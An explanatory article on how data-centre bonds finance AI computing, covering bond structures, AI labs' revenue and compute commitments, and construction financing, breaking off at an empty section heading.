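# Data-centre bonds and the AI capital cycle: does the debt behind AI computing depend on the labs' revenue?

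## What is a data-centre bond, and where does the money to repay it come from?

A data-centre bond is a loan from many investors that pays for the buildings, and sometimes the chips, that companies use to run artificial intelligence. These bonds were a small part of finance until 2025, but they now fund a growing share of the compute (chips and time on them) that AI labs use. A lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models and buys or rents compute on a large scale; OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. The labs own little of this equipment. Other companies build it, often with borrowed money, and the labs pay to use it.

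The builders do not have enough cash of their own to cover the whole cost. Morgan Stanley and Moody's estimate that cost at $3 trillion or more over the coming years, and JPMorgan, which includes power supplies, estimates more than $5 trillion, according to a Bloomberg guide to AI debt that Insurance Journal carried in 2026.

### Bonds, yields, ratings and leases

The buyer of a bond lends money to a borrower, who pays interest on fixed dates, at a rate called the coupon, and repays the principal (the sum borrowed) by a final date called the maturity. Investors can sell most bonds to each other before then, so a bond's price changes even though the payments stay the same.

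A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns if the borrower pays, and it rises when the bond's price falls. For example, an investor who buys a bond for $1,000 and receives $1,050 in one year earns 5%. If other investors then start to doubt the borrower and the price drops to $980, the next buyer would earn 7.1% from the same $1,050 payment.

Some of any yield is only the reward for waiting, which the yield on a government bond of similar length measures. The rest is the spread, the reward for taking the borrower's risk. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a one-year government bond yields 4%, the spread in the example went from 100 basis points to 314. For comparison, Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts spreads across the investment-grade market in the high 70s. (Matt Brill manages investment-grade bonds for the asset manager Invesco,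 which may hold some of the debt that the article describes.)

"Investment grade" is a credit rating of BBB- or better, or the equivalent on the scale of an agency such as Moody's or S&P. It means the agency considers the borrower unlikely to default. Debt rated lower is called high-yield or "junk", and many insurers and pension funds can hold little or none of it. In 2025, according to the guide in Insurance Journal, investment-grade companies sold five-year notes with coupons of roughly 4% to 4.5%, while junk-rated builders of particular data centres paid around 7% to 9%.

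A lease commits a tenant to pay rent for a building or a machine over a set term. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company created for one transaction, to own the asset and owe the debt. A developer who wants to build a data centre typically sets up an SPV, the tenant signs a lease with it, and the SPV borrows against that lease. If the developer goes bankrupt, its other creditors cannot take the data centre, and if the data centre fails, its lenders normally have no claim on the developer's other property. A project bond is a bond that the SPV repays from one site's income, with that site as security.

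Most investors never see these contracts. Bisnow's *Wall Street Is Funding The AI Build-Out With Bonds* describes how developers sell such bonds under Rule 144A, which since 1990 has let borrowers sell bonds to large institutions without registering them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Data-centre developers made little use of the rule until 2025, when Meta's partners sold $27.3 billion of bonds for a single campus in Louisiana.

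### One dollar's way to the bondholder

Suppose a software firm spends a dollar on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic is a convenient example because in October 2026 it published an S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the US public.

**From the customer to the lab.** Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owes fees for its account's use at the published rates. The customer can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, whereas Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice. So the customer must pay for what it has used but doesn't have to buy any more. Large customers can negotiate other terms, but *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises paying by consumption, and that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term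 commitment. To change this, Anthropic has been offering lower rates to customers who promise a minimum spend over several years. Its contracted but undelivered sales stood at about $10.8 billion in June, or roughly four months of revenue at the first-half pace.

**From the lab to the cloud company.** The lab rents compute from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips. The terms here are much harder on the buyer. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending however little its customers use, an arrangement called take-or-pay. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's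 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Some very large commitments are less binding than they appear, though. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may cancel on 90 days' notice. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but under the terms SpaceX described in May 2026, Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any given time. CoreWeave had $66.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of 2025, but that revenue is conditional on CoreWeave delivering the service and keeping it available.

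**From the cloud company to the building's owner.** A hyperscaler that owns its building skips this step. Neoclouds mostly rent. *Neoclouds*, a 2026 survey of six of them, found that CoreWeave was running 49 data centres in March and leasing essentially all of them. The tenant must pay rent for the whole term of the lease, even if its own customers leave. A common exception, included in some leases, lets the tenant leave if the building is finished very late.

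This link and the one before it can also merge when a lab takes the place of a cloud company. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and house them in dedicated buildings that others run for it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The SPV that owns the building must pay bondholders interest and principal on set dates under the bond's contract, the indenture. Its only business is collecting rent, so lenders take care over where the rent goes. According to *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*, by the law firm White & Case, the tenant usually pays into a "lockbox", an account controlled by an independent trustee. The trustee sets aside the money needed for debt payments before the developer gets anything. Many of these bonds also have a cash sweep, which requires the SPV to offer to buy back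 bonds with half of its surplus cash before it pays a dividend.

Each company along the way keeps some of the dollar for power, wages and profit, so only a fraction reaches the end. The obligations also get longer and stricter, from the software firm, which can leave today, to the landlord, which may have debts that run for twenty years.

Each promise binds only the two parties who made it. A bondholder has a claim on the SPV, and the SPV has a claim on its tenant, but neither can demand anything from the software firm. This helps the bondholder more often than one might expect. If Anthropic lost its customers, Amazon would still owe its lenders and could pay them from retail sales and ordinary cloud business. John Medina of Moody's says in the Insurance Journal guide that companies with very profitable older businesses support most of the investment. A neocloud in Amazon's position might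 have nothing else to pay with.

### Why the labs do not borrow the money themselves

A lab could cut out most of the chain by selling its own bonds and building its own data centres. Labs mostly do not, and the plainest reason is the high interest they would have to pay. When xAI, Elon Musk's lab (now part of SpaceX), raised $5 billion of bonds and loans in 2025, the fixed-rate part carried a 12.5% coupon. At that rate, $10 billion of debt costs $1.25 billion a year in interest. An investment-grade company borrowing the same amount for five years at the time would have paid $400 million to $450 million a year.

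Anthropic's filing shows a more recent interest rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes from the chip designer Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. If it compounds yearly, each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 of debt over five years. Broadcom profits when Anthropic uses more chips, so a lender with no chips to sell might well have charged a higher rate.

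The debt is this expensive, even though the company's first-half revenue rose 1,300% in a year, because bondholders get no share of the growth. At best, they receive their interest and principal on time, so they focus on how the company would fare in bad years. A lab whose customers can leave without notice has little evidence to offer them about that. Shareholders can accept the risk because they also gain from the good years. CoreWeave's borrowing shows how much investors value a chance to share in the growth. It paid around 9% on its ordinary junk bonds in 2025, but only 1.75% on a convertible bond, which the company may be able to settle in shares if the share price climbs to a preset level.

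By the autumn of 2026, some lenders were not only charging more but also restricting who could borrow. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that credit for compute now depends on whether the borrower has a source of repayment unaffected by the price of compute. Feeley cites Musk, who wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk is not neutral, since SpaceX has rocket and satellite revenue and was boasting of its own $40 billion of debt for chips. Still, a lab that sells only AI cannot meet the condition Feeley describes.

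Anthropic also has little to pledge as collateral, because it rents almost everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and had signed some $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. This is partly a choice. Global Data Center Hub interprets the filing as a plan to lock in buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips. According to the filing, cloud providers and chip partners have also supported some of the construction with their capital or credit. In effect, the lab borrows through its landlords, since its rent has to cover their interest. When a more creditworthy company has signed or guaranteed the lease, that interest is lower than the lab would pay alone.

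### Five kinds of debt

A lender needs to know whose money will repay the debt and what it can seize if that money doesn't arrive. The debt behind AI compute falls into five kinds based on these two factors. In the table, a backstop is a promise by a stronger company, the guarantor, to pay within stated limits if the tenant does not.

| Kind of debt | Who pays | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's corporate bond | The hyperscaler, from all of its businesses | Usually none |
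| Project bond, investment-grade tenant | The SPV, from the rent of a strong tenant | The site and its lease |
| Project bond, weaker tenant with a backstop | The SPV, from the tenant's rent; the guarantor, within limits, if the tenant fails | The site and its lease, plus the rights under the backstop |
| Project bond, weaker tenant without a backstop | The SPV, from the tenant's rent alone | The site and its lease |
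| Debt secured on chips | The company that owns the chips, from the rent for them | The chips and the rental contract |

The corporate bond is the simplest. Amazon owes the money, and what Amazon built with it makes no difference to the claim.

Meta's Louisiana campus is the model for a project bond with an investment-grade tenant. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) named Beignet borrowed over $27 billion, and The Information reports that the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of the debt. The investment firm Blue Owl put in about $2.5 billion of equity and owns 80% of the site, while Meta keeps 20%. The debt is not on Meta's balance sheet, but Meta's rent repays it. Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the asset is worth less than a set amount when the lease ends.

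Meridian is an example of a borrower with a weaker tenant and a backstop. It raised $5.7 billion in April 2026 to build two data centres in Indiana. Fluidstack, a young cloud company, holds the lease, and Google has promised to cover the rent if Fluidstack does not. Investors bid for more than three times the bonds on offer, but these were still high-yield bonds. They are not Google's debt, despite its promise, and White & Case say such bonds carry a distinctive risk because the buildings do not exist yet and construction can go wrong. *Neoclouds* reports that Google has guaranteed the lease at all five of Fluidstack's US sites so that the landlord could borrow.

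Developers have sold more than $8 billion of junk bonds for projects leased to CoreWeave, according to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web. Where no stronger company backstops the lease, bondholders depend on CoreWeave's ability to keep paying rent and, if it stops, on what another tenant would pay for the building.

Debt secured on chips has the same structure, but the collateral wears out. In 2025 Valor Equity Partners, an xAI investor, set out to arrange about $20 billion of debt and equity for an SPV that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI. Such debt typically runs for five years, which is how long owners expect the chips to keep any value, though they may lose it sooner. Feeley cites a SemiAnalysis index showing that the spot rent of Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025.

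Some debt doesn't fit neatly into the table. CoreWeave's own junk bonds are corporate debt, but CoreWeave lacks a hyperscaler's other businesses to help repay them. Bank loans lasting three to five years often fund construction, and bonds replace them once the building earns rent; these loans can be classified the same way as the bonds. Oracle is harder to classify. It had an investment-grade rating in early 2026, though only two steps above junk, and banks arranged $38 billion of loans for sites in Wisconsin and Texas, relying on Oracle as the intended tenant. In the table, this counts as debt with an investment-grade tenant, but Oracle wants the sites for its Stargate contract with OpenAI, so the money for the rent is supposed to come from an AI lab.

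### The size of the market in 2026

Corporate bonds are the largest visible part. By Brill's count at the end of November, Amazon had issued $63 billion of bonds in 2026 plus about $36 billion in foreign currencies, and Alphabet $45 billion plus about $35 billion. Meta and Oracle had issued $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. The total was about $229 billion, against the $777 billion that analysts expected the same five companies to spend on buildings and equipment over the year. Their existing businesses, new shares and other financing have to supply the rest. The amount raised from new shares is substantial. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) put the five companies' combined debt and equity raising at $255 billion already by June.

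This borrowing is big enough to change the bond market. The five companies had issued $132 billion of bonds in the United States by the end of July, or 11% of all investment-grade supply, according to figures from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. In the whole of 2025, they issued $93.3 billion, or 6%.

Junk bonds for US AI infrastructure reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, according to PitchBook data reported by White & Case. That was already more than double the total for 2025. The Next Web puts the total at about $30 billion by mid-year. Totals that include loans are much higher. Gorbounov and Amdekar, analysts at the credit research firm Octus, find that junk-rated and unrated AI infrastructure companies had raised more than $107 billion of debt by early May, including some they had not yet drawn. The analysts think the seven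 largest companies may need over $400 billion more within four years. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some bonds twice.

Worldwide AI debt issuance then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). The hyperscalers' figures are consistent with a slowdown. If Vanguard and Brill count the same dollar bonds, the five companies sold only about $26 billion of them between the end of July and the end of November.

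## Can the labs' revenue cover the compute they have promised to buy?

The labs' current revenue can't cover the compute they have promised to buy. Anthropic owes about $71 billion, mostly for compute, in the year to September 2027. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its latest quarterly pace, and the bills after that are larger. OpenAI has promised even more relative to its revenue. Both labs need to grow, and until they do, shareholders have to make up the difference. How much the labs need to grow depends largely on which promises they could get out of.

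### What the labs earn

Anthropic earned $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and more than the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026. It published the third-quarter results on November 2, in an amendment to its S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, according to the analysis newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.

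Anthropic's costs grew faster than its revenue, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from a non-cash accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The main causes of the operating loss were $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, also non-cash, and $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Operating margin, excluding stock pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%.

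Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The ratio was still far lower than in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It has fallen since 2025 because revenue grew faster than the bill for capacity that Anthropic had committed to in advance. If revenue stopped growing while new capacity kept arriving, the ratio would rise again.

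OpenAI is private, so its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors. Revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the quarter's performance nearly 20% below the company's own projection.

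The $50 billion is an annualised rate, and it is partly a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customer usage. That may be one reason the figure exceeds four times third-quarter revenue, which would be $40 billion.

The two labs' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic counts sales that its cloud partners make and OpenAI does not, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Before October, investors were circulating a figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI, which they had scaled up to match Anthropic's method. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares in several computing companies fell on the day the Financial Times published the lower number.

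The difference in losses is much clearer. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. Its revenue was $10 billion, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic spent $1.03. OpenAI spent $2.60 per dollar in 2025, so it has not improved much. Its audited accounts for that year showed $34 billion of costs and $13.07 billion of revenue, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

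### How durable is businesses' spending on AI?

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so a creditor can learn very little about next year's revenue from its contracts. The sales under contract in June would cover only about eight weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace. The creditor has to rely instead on how customers have behaved so far.

Anthropic's existing customers have mostly bought more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% at the end of September. This rate compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year ago, counting those who left as zero. At 900%, the group spends about nine times as much, so the increase from the remaining customers far exceeded the revenue lost from departures.

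That is a strong result, but it comes from a single year in which the models got much better and many firms were using them seriously for the first time. When spending grows this fast, the total can rise even if many customers leave. A firm that increased its spending ninefold without signing a long contract is also free to cut it. Nobody has yet seen how these customers act in a recession, or after their finance departments have spent a few years working out which uses pay for themselves.

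Anthropic's customer base is fairly broad. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. But Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the top five customers' share of third-quarter revenue at 21%. That is about $3.6 billion, or an average of more than $700 million each. Anthropic could replace a few hundred small accounts more easily than one of these five.

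Anthropic could also lose some revenue by enforcing its own usage policy. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company estimates that customers who violated the policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

Labs charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Competitors have been cutting their prices, and Anthropic has followed to some extent. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have risen without the reductions and discounts.

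A larger price cut would be harder to absorb. If the price of a token falls by 30%, customers have to use 43% more tokens (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) to bring revenue back to where it was. Meanwhile, the lab still owes its suppliers the same amount under its take-or-pay contracts. The lab can end up better off if its engineers keep getting more tokens from each chip, or if cheaper tokens attract enough new work, but neither is guaranteed.

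Revenue has also shifted between labs with the quality of their latest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. OpenAI's revenue jumped that quarter, but its sales went flat after it released GPT-6.2 to a poor reception. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, adds that Google's newest model has been taking market share.

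Two quarters of data are limited evidence, but they suggest that total spending on AI is steadier than spending with any one lab. Which lab customers choose matters a lot to a creditor who depends on a contract with OpenAI, but it may not matter to the owner of a data centre that any lab could use.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October prospectus, and as much as $750 billion after adding chip leases. A September count that Parekh discusses came to $517 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which adds up contracts at face value, puts the total at $671.5 billion. Anthropic's own figures were $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion eight days later.

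Most of the spread comes from what each total includes. Anthropic's total covers purchases and leases of every kind, including leases that have not yet begun, while the $475 billion covers only cloud contracts. The totals also depend on their date, because Anthropic keeps signing new commitments. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the amendment.

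The totals also mix different kinds of promises. The "at least $475 billion" counts a SpaceX contract at its maximum of $120.5 billion, although Anthropic can leave the contract long before spending that much. Anthropic's own total excludes additional computing on Google's chips, due for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which the company expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Including it would take Anthropic's total past $1 trillion. Zinner warns that adding up the disclosed amounts would not show how much Anthropic must pay regardless of what it uses.

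The contracts are more informative. The table takes their terms from Zinner's account and the amended amounts from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
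| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above, and also for any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the strongest claims on Anthropic because their contracts set firm minimums. If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it has to pay the difference. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. The suppliers still have to build the capacity before the money arrives. As Zinner points out, a right to payment does not ensure that Anthropic will have the money when it is due.

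AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, which implies about $165 billion beyond these three contracts. It classifies another $218 billion as partly cancelable. These figures are a rough guide because they depend on how a small publication classified long contracts.

**The SpaceX contract** is both the most expensive and the easiest to leave. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $37 billion a year, more than the three firm minimums combined. In the spring, the price was less than half as high and either side could give notice after three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the changes through the two companies' filings. The earliest exit is now early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May 2027 for the other. From then on,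 Anthropic's firm commitment at any time is about three months' payments, or $9.3 billion.

SpaceX can leave on the same notice. It told US regulators in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, and Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. So the clause protects Anthropic if demand falls, but Anthropic may lose the capacity if demand rises and another customer offers more.

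Anthropic says that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments it reported on November 2 is under contracts that it could terminate or that have conditions to be met before they start. Typically, the supplier must first secure financing, a building or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so almost all of the flexibility is in later years and next year's bill is close to fixed.

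These contracts are hard to use as security because a supplier may need a signed contract from Anthropic to borrow, but the contract takes effect only if the supplier has borrowed. If lenders lose confidence in Anthropic, some of its commitments will not take effect, even if it cancels nothing.

### What OpenAI has promised to buy

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to add up its commitments from suppliers' disclosures. AIStockWire's total is $730.4 billion. About $300 billion of this is with Oracle for the Stargate data centres. OpenAI committed another $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud in its October 2025 corporate restructuring. The total also includes $138 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave.

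Neither side has disclosed how OpenAI could cancel the contracts that cover most of this money. The terms may be as strict as Anthropic's or much looser. Oracle says it has all the funding for its side of the contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), but a creditor cannot tell from that whether OpenAI must keep paying.

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates that OpenAI's disclosed agreements will cost it a total of $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. The annual bill would peak at $184 billion in 2031. These figures add up to more than the four contracts above, so Moerdler must be counting others. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported $750 billion. Moerdler assumes that every contract goes to plan, but notes that payments start only as suppliers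 deliver capacity in stages, and that late or cancelled data centres would reduce the total. Moerdler also treats the CoreWeave amount as a ceiling, with no guaranteed minimum.

OpenAI's plans are larger than its contracts. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute in February, and that the figure in its presentation was $856 billion by July. A plan creates no debt, but the increase came months before sales went flat, and a company planning to buy that much has presumably been signing contracts in the expectation of much higher revenue.

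### A worked example

The calculation starts with Anthropic, which has published a partial schedule of payments. EconoTimes reports from the November 10 filing that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. Substantially all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If Anthropic pays evenly within each period, its yearly bill is:

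- $71 billion in the year to September 2027;
- $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030 ($380.9 billion over three and a quarter years);
- $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045 ($449.3 billion over fifteen years).

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. Its compute commitments are front-loaded, so whether it can pay for them depends on its revenue through 2030. The low commitments after that are a little misleading, because a lab still competing in 2031 will have signed new contracts by then.

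Revenue must at least equal the compute bill, but the company also has to pay for staff and other costs. A more realistic target is the third-quarter ratio, when compute took 58% of revenue and the company roughly broke even. At that ratio, a compute bill of $117 billion requires revenue of about $202 billion.

The middle of the expensive period is the spring of 2029, about 2.75 years after the middle of the third quarter of 2026. The yearly growth Anthropic needs is therefore:

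(202 ÷ 68)^(1 ÷ 2.75) − 1 ≈ 49%

OpenAI has no published schedule, so the example uses Bernstein's figure of a $184 billion peak in 2031, the $50 billion annualised revenue from November, and the same 58% ratio. That ratio is favourable to OpenAI, which currently spends far more than it earns.

| | Anthropic, average year, October 2027 to 2030 | OpenAI, 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $117 billion | $184 billion |
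| Present yearly pace of revenue | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Growth needed for revenue to equal the bill | 22% a year | 33% a year |
| Growth needed for compute to take 58% of revenue | 49% a year | 50% a year |

Both labs have recently grown much faster than 50% a year, and Anthropic grew by nearly that much in the third quarter alone. But both must now grow quickly from a far larger base, and OpenAI has to start growing again. In its prospectus, as quoted by Kahn, Anthropic predicts that its growth will decline over time, but says that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

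For Anthropic, the next twelve months are more demanding than the average suggests, because the compute bill rises suddenly. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need about $122 billion of revenue over four quarters, which means growing 25% every quarter. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that if revenue keeps growing at the third-quarter rate, the next four quarters will bring in $193.6 billion, and the bill will be easy to pay. If growth keeps slowing as quickly as it did between the second and third quarters, they will bring in $81.7 billion, and compute payments will take 87% of it.

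OpenAI's difficulty is in the years before the peak. Even if its revenue grew by 50% a year from December 2026, it would total about $520 billion from 2027 through 2030, less than Bernstein's $614 billion for compute. Some of the $614 billion may fall in 2026 or earlier, but revenue would still fall short once OpenAI had paid its staff and other costs.

The result for Anthropic depends heavily on the assumption that it pays for all its commitments. If it did not have to pay for any of the conditional and terminable ones, and all of those payments were due before 2031, its average bill from October 2027 would be $53 billion instead of $117 billion. Revenue growth of about 11% a year would then be enough to cover it. But the schedule leaves out Google chip capacity that could add $31 billion to $38 billion a year between 2028 and 2031. The plausible range is very wide, and most of the uncertainty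 is about how much Anthropic will owe under its contracts, rather than how much its customers will spend.

### How long could shareholders' money fill the gap?

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. Nearly all of the cash came from investors. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its flotation in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may not get all of that, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also covers shares sold by existing shareholders, who keep the proceeds. The September balance and the flotation together give the company at most about $213 billion, excluding the unused credit.

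This is enough to survive a serious slowdown. On the weaker of the two paths, revenue levels off at about $84 billion a year. If Anthropic's other costs stay at their third-quarter rate of about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charges, and it buys no compute beyond its commitments, it would be short by about $12 billion in the first year and $56 billion a year from October 2027. By the end of 2030 it would have used about $193 billion, leaving a small reserve just as the scheduled bills fall.

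That outcome roughly matches the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described. Amodei said in December 2025, in remarks quoted by EconoTimes, that the company commits to compute based on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects growth to be better than this about nine times in ten. Anthropic signed its largest contracts after he said this, but the arithmetic is consistent with the policy. However, another large price cut, or higher pay for researchers, could use up the remaining $20 billion.

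An actual fall in revenue would be much worse. If sales dropped to half their present pace and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money around March 2029 under the same assumptions. If it could get out of its conditional and terminable commitments, and all of those payments were due before 2031, it would still have nearly $20 billion at the end of 2030. Its suppliers would then lose that revenue, and some of them will have borrowed to build the capacity.

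Anthropic can also get money from its suppliers. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion. But Amazon releases its funds only as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, and Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A fall in revenue could therefore delay Google's money when Anthropic most needed it. Broadcom's financing for chip rent also lets Anthropic postpone some payments, at the 9% interest described earlier.

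OpenAI has less financial slack. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which may not all be cash, and it expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but its compute bills are rising. According to Stan, the July presentation projected a total cash burn of $278 billion, more than twice what OpenAI has now. OpenAI made that projection before its sales fell nearly 20% short.

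OpenAI has to keep raising money, which depends on the same growth it needs to pay its suppliers. Forlini reports that it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought. The company hopes to go public in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price in early December, so investors are still willing to pay for the growth of a lab they think is winning.

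## How does rent on a data centre repay its debt?

The buyers of a project bond depend on one tenant paying rent on one site from the planned date, rather than on a lab's revenue as a whole. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that advises on these deals, argues that the rating of such a bond is in substance a rating of the lease. But most of the junk-rated bonds that developers sold in 2026 mature in 2031, before the rent can repay them in full, so the building's owner will have to borrow again even if the tenant pays all its rent on time.

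### Raising the money and building

A developer normally starts with its own money and a bridge loan, a short-term loan that it later repays with a larger one. Applied Digital, which is building a campus for CoreWeave in North Dakota, arranged a $300 million bridge loan about six weeks before it issued a June 2026 bond for one of the buildings, according to its *Indenture* (2026).

Junk bonds often replace the construction loan before the building is finished, so their buyers take on risks that a bank would otherwise carry. By early November 2026, developers had delivered only 468 of the 4,063 megawatts of computing capacity that 20 junk-rated data-centre bonds were financing. These figures come from *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a newsletter analysis based on Morgan Stanley's bond-by-bond tracker and reposted on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

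An unfinished building earns no rent, but its bond pays interest from the start. The SPV therefore borrows a bit more than the building needs, puts the extra into a debt service reserve account, and pays the early interest from there. Cipher Mining (2026) said its bond for a data centre in Andrews, Texas, would pay to finish the building, fill the reserve, and return about $61.5 million that the parent company had already put in. Returning that money reduces the owner's stake, so a bond buyer needs to know how much of the owner's money will remain.

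If the building costs more than planned, the reserve doesn't help much, because it exists to pay interest. Many deals therefore include a completion guarantee, in which the developer's parent promises to pay for finishing the work. These promises vary a lot:

- Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes an uncapped guarantee covering all but one of the sites behind its $3.3 billion bond, which CoreWeave will occupy.
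- TeraWulf reports a guarantee of at most $100 million for a campus in Abernathy, backed by a reserve account.

The uncapped guarantee is worth only as much as Core Scientific can pay, while the capped one is at least backed by an account. Both cover completion of the building, not repayment of the bond, so if the building opens on time and the tenant then stops paying, the parent owes bondholders nothing under its completion guarantee.

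### How the rent is divided

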